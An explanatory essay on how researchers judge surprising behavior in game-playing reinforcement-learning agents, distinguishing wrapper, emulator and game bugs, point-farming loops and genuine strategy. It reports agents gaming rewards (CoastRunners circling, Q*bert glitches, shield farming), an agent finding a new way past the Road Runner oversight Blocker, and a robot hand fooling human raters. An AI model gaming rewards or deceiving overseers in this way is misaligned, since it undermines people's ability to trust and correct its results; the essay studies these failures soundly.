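# Bug or strategy: judging surprising behavior in game-playing AI agents

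## What happens between the agent and the score

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers often develop and test agents on video games, which are fast and inexpensive to run and keep score automatically. A rising score usually means better play, but not always. Suppose an agent has averaged about 8,000 points on an old Atari game for weeks, then suddenly scores 800,000. In the video, the character hops about with no visible plan, parts of the screen flash, and the score keeps climbing long after the level should have ended. Something much like this happened with an agent playing Q*bert.

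Someone now has to work out how the agent earned those 800,000 points. It may have found a strategy that no person had tried. Or it may have triggered an error in the original 1980s game, in the modern software that imitates the old console, or in the researchers' own code. The explanation affects what the researchers can publish and what they need to fix, but they can rarely determine it from the video alone.

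### Learning from points

At each step the agent receives an observation, usually the screen image, and picks an action, such as a joystick movement. It then receives a new observation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Most agents maximize a discounted sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early points worth a little more than late ones. The agent gets very little other information. In the 2013 experiments that began the modern run of Atari results, the neural network processed only the pixels and the game score, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

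The in-game score is a convenient reward because it already exists, so researchers don't have to invent a measure of success for each of sixty games. The people who designed the scoring also had no stake in any learning algorithm. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives this independence as one reason for choosing Atari games as a test.

Agents also earn points often, while they may almost never reach the game's actual goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back out. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many of the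 high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

Researchers did not always expect this problem. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) said the score could be read as a reward "without issue". In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues warned that score is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", since in some games an agent can maximize it by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what people would call the main goal. They still used score because other researchers did.

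### The layers

Several pieces of software sit between a joystick movement and the number the agent receives, and a fault in any of them can change the score. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), for example, is the standard research package for the Atari 2600 console. Bellemare and colleagues built it on Stella, an open-source emulator, which imitates the console so that its original games run on a modern computer. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports that ALE is still the most-used benchmark in the field.

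**The game program.** Atari sold each game as a cartridge whose read-only memory (ROM) held the code, typically two to four kilobytes. Researchers run a copy of that code from a file, also called a ROM. The release post *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7* (2021) points out that publishers sold Breakout with different color encodings in different parts of the world, so copies of the game can look very different on screen. ALE therefore began to accept only files that match a published list of digital fingerprints.

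A game bug is a programming error in the game itself. From outside, it looks like odd behavior in a game that otherwise runs normally, and it should recur on any machine that runs the same code faithfully. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) first documented one such bug in Montezuma's Revenge, where a badly aimed jump uses up a key and gives a reward. The key then reappears, so the agent can repeat this forever.

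An agent can also keep scoring points without any bug in the game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, saw an agent in Bank Heist learn that bonuses reappear after a change of level. It spent the rest of its training collecting the same bonus until time ran out. They saw very similar behavior in Kangaroo and three other games. In a point-farming loop like this, the agent repeats a rewarded action indefinitely, using mechanics that work as programmed. There is some evidence that such loops come from the games' rules. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, with no ROM or emulator, and report that agents find identical shortcuts in the originals and the rewritten versions, naming Kangaroo and Bank Heist. If those are the loops that Toromanoff and colleagues saw, they are unlikely to come from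 a stray error in the old code or the Stella emulator, because a rewrite from the rules would probably have lost it. But Delfosse's team also compared its versions with the originals by playing them side by side, so it could have copied a quirk along with the rules.

The Atari 2600 had a 1.19 MHz processor and only 128 bytes of working memory. To work within these limits, many games draw an object only on every second frame. People saw a solid object because 1970s television screens glowed long enough to hide the gaps. An agent that receives single frames may get one in which the enemy is missing, and to an observer it then seems to ignore the enemy for no reason. Researchers usually merge neighboring frames to prevent this.

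Most experiments don't use a console. The console still matters as the standard of comparison, because an emulator bug is behavior that occurs under emulation and not on the original machine. Even a setup with real hardware may not provide that comparison. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a real joystick and follows the game through a camera, but the game runs in ALE on a small modern computer.

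**The emulator.** Researchers use emulators mainly for speed. In 2012, ALE could run a game at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the original rate. Emulator faults tend to look like machine breakdowns, such as a game freezing or failing to load. Toromanoff and colleagues found that BattleZone consistently, and Yars' Revenge occasionally, reached a state in which more than 20 hours of random button presses neither earned a point nor ended the game. They blamed the emulator. They may be right, but the evidence they offer is the freeze itself, which a bug in the cartridge would also produce.

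A less visible problem was that the same inputs did not always produce the same game in ALE. Machado and colleagues described ALE in 2017 as fully deterministic, but the 2021 release post reports that some games generate their own random numbers from the state of the console. The maintainers had observed the effect in 20% of the games they support. Anyone who replayed a suspicious run in one of those games and got a different result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

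**The wrapper** is the researchers' code between the game and the agent, which passes on images and actions and computes the reward. In ALE, it includes separate code for each game that works out the score and whether the game has ended. Mistakes here are ordinary programming mistakes, and *ALE Release Notes* (2026), the change log of the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the package, lists many of them. The developers corrected how ALE detects the end of a game in Q*bert and Chopper Command and how it counts lives in Gravitar. As late as May 2026, they fixed an optional control scheme in which trying to move down and left produced the wrong action. Such a mistake shows up as an episode that ends too early or runs too long, or as an agent that never seems to learn a particular move.

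Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to cast doubt on a score. Toromanoff and colleagues judged a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong because it seemed impossible to collect that many points in the 30 minutes of play allowed.

The wrapper typically computes the reward by subtracting the previous frame's score from the current one. This goes wrong when a counter runs out of digits. In Asterix, Toromanoff and colleagues saw scores climb to a million and then collapse to random values, because the agent received a reward of about minus one million. They attributed this to the emulator as well, but the subtraction explains it even if every other part works correctly. If the counter stands at 999,950 and the player earns 100 points, the counter rolls over to 50, and the reward is 50 − 999,950 = −999,900. These agents were playing almost perfectly, but a weaker agent that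 never reached a million could have ranked above them in published results.

Many researchers then alter the reward again before it reaches the agent. Because scores differ enormously between games, they commonly keep only the reward's sign, so any gain counts as +1 and any loss as −1. This changes which play is best. In Bowling, Toromanoff and colleagues found an agent that avoided strikes, because ten strikes in a row produce one large reward, which counts as 1, while knocking pins down one at a time produces many small ones. Keeping only the sign also favors loops. With γ at 0.99, collecting a small bonus every ten steps forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 10.5, while finishing the level is worth 1 plus whatever comes after, however many points the game awards for it. When this step is at fault, the agent seems to play badly on purpose, and does so more effectively as training continues.

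Some oddities come from the agent alone. If a game always unfolds the same way, an agent can memorize a sequence of button presses and score well without reacting to the screen. The usual test is sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the new one, so memorized sequences fail. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, ALE does this with a probability of 0.25 by default, the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag. An agent may also stand still in Breakout because it has not learned to press the fire button that starts the game. On video this looks just like the freeze in BattleZone, but Toromanoff and colleagues rightly call it "definitely not a bug".

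### Five verdicts

An investigator who has worked through the layers can end up in one of five places.

| Verdict | Where the cause lies | What it implies for the published score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper fault | The researchers' own code, including the reward calculation | The number does not measure play; withdraw or recompute it | Correct the code and train again |
| Emulator bug | The imitation of the console | Not comparable with scores from the original machine | Correct or replace the emulator, then train again |
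| Game bug | The original game program | A person could earn it on a console; comparison depends on whether the human scores allowed the bug | Leave the game alone and disclose the bug, or detect and block it |
| Point-farming loop | The scoring rules, with every mechanic working | Correct as a score, weak as evidence of progress through the game | Change the reward, or measure something besides points |
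| Strategy | The agent's play, including its use of features the researchers did not know about | Stands | None |

The table doesn't use the word "exploit" because it fits any of the first four rows. An exploit is behavior that raises the agent's score through a bug or an oversight, wherever the fault lies.

The agent has no access to this table. A hundred points enter the learning calculation as the same number whether they come from a treasure, a glitch or a misread memory address. The accompanying images may differ, and an agent can learn to recognize a flashing screen, but nothing in its input marks the flashing as illegitimate. If the flashing precedes reward, training makes the actions that cause it more frequent.

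Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which researchers were training agents to control small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but the video showed that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the research software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and won the battles, and the agents were rewarded for the wins.

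### Exploiting a reward, exploiting an environment

*AI Finds A Way* sorts such cases into two kinds. In the first, the reward is at fault, and the agent's behavior is valid under the scoring rules but misses the goal behind them, as with the monster-killing agents in NetHack. In the second, the reward may be sensible, but the environment contains a glitch or omits a constraint that lets the agent bypass the challenge. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers generally fix the first kind by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment.

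Dharna and colleagues also concede that the line between reward and environment cases is "necessarily fuzzy", since rewards and environmental constraints define a task together. In one experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world without edges learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues file this case under environments but say it could easily have gone under rewards. They file the StarCraft case under environments too, because the researchers there changed how the game handles its boundary. If those researchers had penalized the agents for leaving instead, the same behavior would have counted as exploiting the reward.

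So the label partly records which repair somebody chose, which makes it less useful to a person who has not chosen one yet. It is also too coarse for the question about the 800,000 points. A point-farming loop falls on the reward side, while game bugs and emulator bugs both fall on the environment side, although a person with an original console could reproduce a game bug but not an emulator bug. The distinction still helps with the narrower question of whether the scoring rules would need to change even if all the software worked perfectly.

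People who agree on what caused a surprising behavior still disagree about whether it was legitimate play. On one view, anything the program allows is fair, and any points the game awards are honestly earned. On another, play must serve the game's purpose. By that standard, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners failed, whatever its score, because it circled to hit reappearing targets and never finished the race. Speedrunners, who compete to complete games as fast as possible, set the rules beforehand and keep a separate leaderboard for each set of rules, so runs with glitches never compete for the same record as runs without them.

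## The view that whatever the program allows is fair play

In February 2015, Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that had learned to play 49 Atari games. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained at a news conference that nobody had told it the rules of any game or how to play (Jacobson, 2015, *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*).

The case for treating all permitted play as fair starts from the fact that DQN had only the program's responses to its own actions to learn from. A person who buys a game also gets a manual and has probably watched other people play. On this view, a move is legal if the program accepts it and awards points for it, because the player never received any other rules.

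Some of the researchers who have thought most about unwanted agent behavior accept a version of this view. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks. They write that for this purpose it "is unimportant" whether the agent used a loophole. They call such behavior "a good sign", since the agent has found a new way to reach the objective its designers set. When the result is unwelcome, they blame the people who specified the task, not the learning algorithm, which did its job. For example, one robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over.

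Krakovna and colleagues limit this tolerance to the testing of algorithms. Anyone who actually wants the blocks stacked has a problem.

The argument contains two claims. The first, that an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it never received, seems hard to dispute. The second is that the agent's score is a good measure of something, and the agent's ignorance of the rule doesn't help to settle whether that is true.

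### Conventions that deserved to be ignored

Defenders of this view also argue that people are often wrong about how to play, and that researchers who rejected every strange-looking move would throw away the discoveries that make learning agents interesting.

Breakout is the usual example. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when hit. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from there. Jacobson reports that the research team had not thought of this. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* lists it among the agent's "surprisingly far-sighted" strategies. It takes some foresight, because the agent has to keep hitting the same narrow part of the wall well before it gets the large reward.

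The tunnel surprised the researchers, but the game's designers expected players to make one. In the manual for the original arcade machine, Atari defined a "breakout", the play that gave the game its name, as clearing an opening in the wall and sending the ball back through it, and promised players a large number of points for doing so. The scoring encourages this play, because bricks in the two front rows are worth 1 point each and the values rise to 3, 5 and 7 toward the back, so the rear half of the wall holds 336 of its 448 points. The designers also made the game harder for anyone who broke through, by shrinking the paddle to half its width. DQN played the home version, but it rediscovered the same strategy.

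This explains why nobody called the tunnel a bug. It also makes Breakout a poor test of the view, because someone who thinks play must serve the game's purpose would approve of the tunnel too.

AlphaGo's Move 37 looked much more like an error. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's Go program played a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn early that this move belongs on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. This was a sensible suspicion, since a person was placing AlphaGo's stones on the board, and a misplaced stone would have been equivalent to a wrapper fault.

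But the operator had made no mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. Once people knew that the program had chosen the move, they had no reason to suspect a bug. The rules of Go are short, public and much older than any computer, and they allow a stone on the fifth line. Move 37 broke only a convention, which turned out to be too strict. Silver says that Go players now regard such a move as reasonable. He also says that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, played against itself for 40 days and rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some in favor of its own, which top players now study.

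Poker players had a similar experience in 2017 with Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. With $100 in the pot, Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with very bad players. After losing to Libratus, the professionals said they would make these bets more often, and Brown reports that bets much larger than the pot have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

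These cases support the claim that a learning system should be free to ignore human habits. They don't show that the code should be the only source of rules, because Go and poker have written rules that exist independently of any program. If a Go program had let AlphaGo place two stones in one turn, everyone would have called that a bug, however many games it won. An Atari game has no separate written rules. Its manual is a short guide for customers, and where it disagrees with the cartridge, the game runs as the cartridge is programmed.

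### The jump that should have cost a life

The rules in the Q*bert manual seem to differ from what the cartridge allows. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colors, while a snake called Coily chases the player. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this game with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. Each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play, and combined the 50 that scored highest into the starting point for the next round. An episode continued after the agent lost a life because the researchers wanted to allow strategies that span several lives.

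One Q*bert agent collected some points and then stopped working toward finishing the level. It waited until Coily, the snake, was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and Coily followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life, but killing Coily earned enough points to gain another, so it could keep repeating the cycle. On this view, the agent had found a good trade, like a sacrifice in chess, and every part of the game was working normally. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* called it a "novel strategy" and reported that no human player was believed to have discovered the agents' tricks.

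The game's manual makes this explanation doubtful. In Parker Brothers' *Q-bert* (1983), a player starts with four lives and earns an extra one after the first five rounds, then one for every four rounds after that. Points don't earn extra lives. An agent that stayed on one level and lost a life with each jump would run out of lives after at most four jumps. The manual describes only one way to get rid of Coily, which is to escape on a flying disc at the side of the pyramid and let the snake fall. The player earns 500 points for this and doesn't lose a life.

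Players offer a simpler explanation. Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT*, a collectors' list of the game's oddities, has an entry marked "BUG" for jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind. The player doesn't lose a life and can push the score past 100,000, where the counter rolls over, without leaving the first pyramid. A separate entry credits the three researchers with a similar trick that starts from a different cube and goes left. In an AtariAge forum discussion opened by mckafka99 (2018), a player called FujiSkunk also described the jump to the right, saying that the death "won't count against you" and that the trick works every time.

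FujiSkunk posted this just after the news about the agents, and the collectors' entry has no date, so neither proves that people found the trick first. But both accounts fit the manual's rule that extra lives come from completed rounds, and the researchers' explanation does not. Both accounts contradict the manual's warning that a player who hops off the side of the pyramid loses a life. Most likely the agent never earned an extra life, and the game just didn't take one away when the agent hopped off. The row of remaining lives at the top of the screen would show whether this is right.

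Collectors called this behavior a bug, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't. In the same paper, they used the word for another agent, which made the platforms flash and the score soar "for a reason unknown to us". They seem to have called the first behavior a strategy and the second a bug because they could explain only the first, and their explanation was probably wrong. The game's designers may have chosen to spare a player who takes the snake along, though nothing in the manual suggests it.

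Someone who treats the code as the rulebook would call the jump fair whether the agent was trading lives or using a programming error, because the program allowed the jump and rewarded it. This approach is useful in practice because researchers can rarely be sure which mechanism was involved, but the verdict doesn't help them find out.

### When an accident becomes a technique

People who make and play games have sometimes accepted an accident in the code as part of the game. The best-known example is the combo in Street Fighter II (1991), a series of blows that an opponent can't interrupt. Special moves in the first Street Fighter required such exact input that many players could hardly perform them, so Capcom set out to make them easier in the sequel. *Street Fighter II designer opens up about the cancelling 'bug'* (Rose, 2013) reports lead designer Akira Nishitani's account that the more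 forgiving input system unintentionally let players start a special move just after a normal attack had hit. According to Capcom Database, a fan-run encyclopedia, the producer, Noritaka Funamizu, recalled noticing something odd during a bug check of the bonus stage in which players smash a car.

The team found the effect interesting, saw that it caused no other trouble, and kept it. Combos later became a staple of fighting games. Nishitani said he "wouldn't call it a bug", because although nobody had anticipated the effect, the team decided to include it during development.

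This shows that an accidental origin doesn't disqualify a technique. An agent that discovered combos in an unfinished version of the game would have found something that millions of people later used. But by Nishitani's account, combos count as a feature because the designers chose to keep them, which is a problem for the view. The code could have been the same before and after that decision, so the program alone could not have settled the question. No designer is known to have made such a choice about the jump in Q*bert.

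### Crashes, corrupted memory and patches

The obvious objection is that a program also "allows", in the sense of failing to prevent, inputs that freeze it or overwrite parts of its memory. The flashing platforms in Q*bert may be an example. In a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), a player later suggested, without having tested it, that the snake's position keeps overwriting the timer that should end the level. If so, it is a stretch to call this a move in Q*bert.

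Defenders of the view can reply that researchers are free to patch anything they dislike without blaming the agent. The corrected program sets new rules, and the old score remains a record of play under the old ones, just as results in a sport survive a later rule change. This fits the view of Krakovna and colleagues, who count the training environment as part of the task specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to walk, but a bug in the simulator let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In their view, the designers had specified the task wrongly by making false assumptions about the simulated physics.

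The reply works well as a defense of the agent, but it creates problems for running experiments. One patch may not be enough. The StarCraft II agents that ran out of bounds did so after their researchers had fixed an earlier exploit, in which the agents let enemy shields recover to earn rewards for damaging them again. Patching an old Atari game also creates a new game, and its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Researchers also have to decide what needs a patch, and since the reason can't come from the code, they must have some idea of proper play that they never wrote into the program.

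The view also leaves unclear which program sets the rules. The agent interacts with the game, the emulator and the wrapper as a single system. If all three count, a wrapper that reads the score from the wrong place in memory has simply changed the rules. In Asterix, where the score counter rolls over at a million, the best strategy would be to stop scoring just short of that, which hardly anyone would call playing well. If only the original game's code counts, this problem disappears, but researchers must then investigate which layer produced the points before they can call the play fair, work the view had seemed to spare them.

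### What a million points would mean

If the fault lies in the game, someone who holds this view consistently has to count all the points the agent earned from the flashing platforms in Q*bert and accept that it deserves its place at the top of the table. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did count the points. They report a mean score of 263,242 for the training run that found the glitch, against 16,673 and 5,137 for two other runs of the same algorithm, and they list the discovery of bugs among the paper's contributions.

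People must have the same freedom. If a human player used the glitch to score a million, as speedrunners use glitches in any% runs, that score would be just as valid. Comparing the agent's million with the score of a person who had never heard of the glitch would then be a poor way to judge which of them plays better.

A wide search with some luck can run into a glitch that a more skillful player never comes near, so a loophole isn't always "a good sign" about the algorithm that found it. Krakovna and colleagues make the plausible argument that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. But the algorithm that found this glitch was basic. It tried large numbers of random changes, and two of its three runs ended with ordinary scores. Holders of the view can still rank algorithms by the points they earn, but they can't also treat that ranking as a measure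 of how well each one avoids Coily and finishes pyramids.

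## The view that play must serve the game's purpose

On a second view of legitimate play, a game's purpose matters more than the score. Most people would say that Q*bert is about dodging the snake and finishing pyramids, not collecting points. On this view, an agent that collects points but abandons that purpose has failed, even if all the software works.

Point-farming loops test this view better than glitches do, because they contain no bug that could settle the argument. The agent scores repeatedly from features that work as designed, such as a target that reappears or a shield that grows back.

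### Circling in the lagoon

The best-known loop comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

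The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timed to reach the targets just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent higher, on average, than human players.

That comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many people played or what they were trying to do. If they were trying to win the race, they weren't competing with the agent. A more telling finding is that the loop earned more points than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, so someone who cared only about points would have been right to stay in the lagoon.

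Later accounts often get the platform wrong. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment. A textbook exercise, Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), also calls it an Atari game. OpenAI's caption describes a web game. The agent trained in Universe, software that let agents operate ordinary programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. The release announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), lists Atari games separately from Flash games, which ran in a web browser. The racing experiments it reports used Flash games. The announcement doesn't name CoastRunners, but the game was almost certainly one of the Flash games.

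This rules out the Stella emulator and any old cartridge code as causes, but a misread score becomes a possible one. Universe couldn't read the score from a Flash game's memory, so a neural network read the digits off the screen, and an error there could have produced a false reward. In this case, the boat kept hitting targets worth points, which explains its rising score without a misread.

### Dying to replay Level 1

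The Atari game Road Runner has a similar loop. Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* gives the goal as outrunning Wile E. Coyote while avoiding desert hazards. The player earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes a "Score Exploit", already known to researchers, in which the agent learns to die at a precise moment on Level 1. The agent then has to repeat part of the level, where it collects more points than it could on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The player starts with three lives, so the loop must end eventually unless the player gets more.

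Unlike the boat, this agent doesn't play well for points. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's play lower its score, although a very different way of playing would raise it. They add that a human gamer would never get stuck there. So even someone who accepts anything the program allows has reason to call it poor play.

Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths as part of an experiment on human oversight. They counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. For four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down version of the game and blocked each action that was about to get the Road Runner killed. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions, and used it in place of the person for the rest of the training, which ran at full speed.

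At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed again because the agent had found a way of getting caught that didn't resemble the Blocker's training examples, which gave it a new version of the exploit. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used as training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Agents with no oversight died about once every 200 frames.

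That is a large improvement, but it also shows how hard it is to turn a purpose into a rule. "No deaths on Level 1" is only a proxy for playing Road Runner properly. It forbids deaths from honest mistakes just as strictly as deaths that look deliberate, and an agent could obey it by staying alive without making progress.

### Staying upstairs in NetHack

The organizers of the 2021 NetHack competition made the game's purpose explicit in the ranking rules. They ranked entries first by the number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No entry came close to winning a game, so in practice the median score decided the order.

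The organizers had some reason to trust the score. In a sample of 20,000 games that people had won, the average was 6.98 million points. The best entry in the competition had a median of 5,300, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score.

Using the median made camping on the early levels attractive. The competition rotated the agent's starting character, and some characters, such as the Tourist, are much weaker than others. One in twenty of the winning entry's games with a Valkyrie, a strong character, scored over 30,000, but such a game raises the median no more than one that scores 6,000, so teams gained more by improving their worst games. Keeping a weak character near the surface protected it from dangerous monsters, although many starved there because they didn't explore enough to find food.

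Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to camp on the top levels, but in at least some entries, people seem to have made that choice. Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to those levels as intentional, and their data show it in the winning neural entry, by a team called RAPH. In that entry, a neural network learned only how to fight and hand-written rules controlled exploration, so the team almost certainly made the decision to stay on the top levels.

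This weakens the excuse that an agent can't break a rule it never received. The programmers knew that the goal of the game was to fetch the amulet and that the organizers wanted entries to try. They also knew how the organizers would break ties. Hambro and colleagues complained that many teams had pursued score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon", but they proposed a new metric, perhaps one that credits achievements along the way, rather than a ban on camping.

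### Letting the shields grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible. To guide the agents toward it, the researchers wrote their own default reward, which gives points for damaging and killing enemy units and a bonus for winning.

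Units of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that can regrow when they stop taking damage. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly let enemy shields regrow so they could damage them again, even when they could have finished off the enemy.

Researchers can sometimes spot this from the total reward. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the same test, the reward is scaled so that the total for one battle should be at most 20, but regrowth can push it higher. A total above 20 means that the agents have destroyed more health and shields than the enemy had at the start. Agents can also farm without exceeding 20, for example by farming one unit and never attacking the others.

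### When a loop beats the finish line

Suppose a loop pays *r* points every *t* seconds, and finishing pays *B* points in total, including whatever the player picks up on the way. An agent that loops for a whole episode of *T* seconds earns *rT/t*. Looping therefore beats finishing when

*T* > *Bt/r*.

In an invented example, the loop earns 30 points every 6 seconds, while finishing earns 1,500 points, takes two minutes and ends the episode. Looping earns as much as finishing after 1,500 × 6 / 30 = 300 seconds, or five minutes.

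| Episode length (invented example) | Finish at once | Loop to the end | Loop, then finish in the last two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1,500 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 10 minutes | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,900 |
| 30 minutes | 1,500 | 9,000 | 9,900 |

The ranking of the two kinds of play reverses as the episode gets longer, so whoever sets the time limit helps decide which one looks better. The last column has the highest score in every row because looping for the two minutes needed to finish would earn only 600 points. An agent that maximized its total would farm for as long as it could and then finish.

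In StarCraft, such an agent would satisfy both views. The reward formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one point for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning the battle. If shield damage counts at the same rate, shooting down 200 points of regrown shield earns as much as winning. Agents could farm shields for most of the battle and then win just before the time limit, when an unfinished battle counts as a defeat. Nobody could detect the farming from their win rate, which would be perfect.

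Real agents may never finish, because they discount later rewards. Saunders and colleagues (Road Runner) and Samvelyan and colleagues (StarCraft) both set the discount factor γ to 0.99 per step. If the agent in the invented example acts ten times a second, the finish is 1,200 steps away, and the 1,500 points for reaching it are worth 1,500 × 0.99¹²⁰⁰, less than a hundredth of a point. The 30 points for the next lap of the loop, 60 steps away, are still worth about 16.

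This agent will keep circling at any episode length, even where finishing would raise its final score. The bonus would have to reach about 2.8 million points to outweigh a single lap. So an agent may never finish because of its discount factor, and its loop doesn't prove that the game's scoring favors looping.

### Blaming the reward

Many researchers would object, as with the block-flipping robot arm, that the fault lies in the reward rather than the play. OpenAI itself presents CoastRunners as a case of a misspecified reward. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, a small reward on the way to the real goal, and warn that such rewards can change which behavior is best.

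This diagnosis suggests a repair. Shaping rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", meaning that researchers give every situation in the game a value, called its potential, and reward the agent only for changes in that value. Leaving discounting aside, a move from situation *s* to situation *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is the potential. If the potential in a boat race is the distance covered along the course, a boat earns 50 points for moving forward 50 meters and loses 50 for drifting back the same distance. A boat that circles in a lagoon and returns to the same spot earns a total of zero, however often it goes around.

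The diagnosis fits StarCraft better than CoastRunners. Samvelyan's team designed the reward for shield damage, whereas OpenAI used the game's own score, which had presumably worked well enough for human players. Dharna and colleagues add that the reward alone didn't cause the circling. The boat might have raced under the same scoring if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon.

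Someone who thinks play must serve a purpose can accept nearly all of this. They can call the boat's run a failure without blaming the boat. A reward is misspecified only if it fails to express the goal it was meant to express. OpenAI's researchers knew their reward was wrong because they already knew the purpose of a boat race. The objection identifies what they should repair, but it still relies on the idea of purpose that it seemed to replace.

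Changing the reward may also fail to change the play. Saunders and colleagues trained a second group of agents without a Blocker and punished each catastrophe instead. In Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain afterward, so dying was never worthwhile. Deaths became much rarer, but the rate didn't seem to be falling toward zero. Similar lapses occurred in the team's Pong experiments because agents that had stopped making the forbidden move gradually forgot what they had learned about the penalty and had to try the move again. These lapses show that behavior on video is an unreliable guide to what earns reward. They aren't evidence of farming, since the agents lost reward through them.

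OpenAI suggested three other remedies: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's play, and training on many similar games so that the agent picks up a "common sense" idea of what such games are for. Each takes the game's purpose from people or from other games, and each can fail. In OpenAI's example, an agent learns from many racing games that the penalty for leaving the road is small, then wrongly applies this where the penalty is large. Human raters can also be fooled. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to the raters to be holding it.

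### Games with no finish line

The common-sense remedy works only if the typical game has a goal such as finishing, and many arcade games have no such goal. In Asteroids (1979), the player shoots drifting rocks, and each cleared screen leads to another until the player runs out of ships. Skilled players learned to leave a rock or two and wait for the small flying saucers, which are worth 1,000 points each. Players earned a spare ship every 10,000 points, so experts could keep doing this for hours, as people trying to set records did.

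This is point farming, since the player puts off clearing the screen to repeat a rewarded action. But the game continues until the player loses, then displays a table of high scores, so it's hard to say what purpose the player has abandoned. Atari evidently disliked the practice, and designed the sequel, Asteroids Deluxe (1981), to make saucer hunting harder. The record chasers were playing badly if the designers' wishes define the game's purpose, but better than anyone else if the high-score table does.

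A game's ending doesn't always show what its purpose is, either. Hambro and colleagues note that some expert NetHack players try to win with the lowest score they can, so the same points can help one player and hurt another. A game can also have a clear purpose without an ending. Road Runner's description mentions no finish line, but a player who keeps letting the coyote catch the bird is plainly not trying to outrun it.

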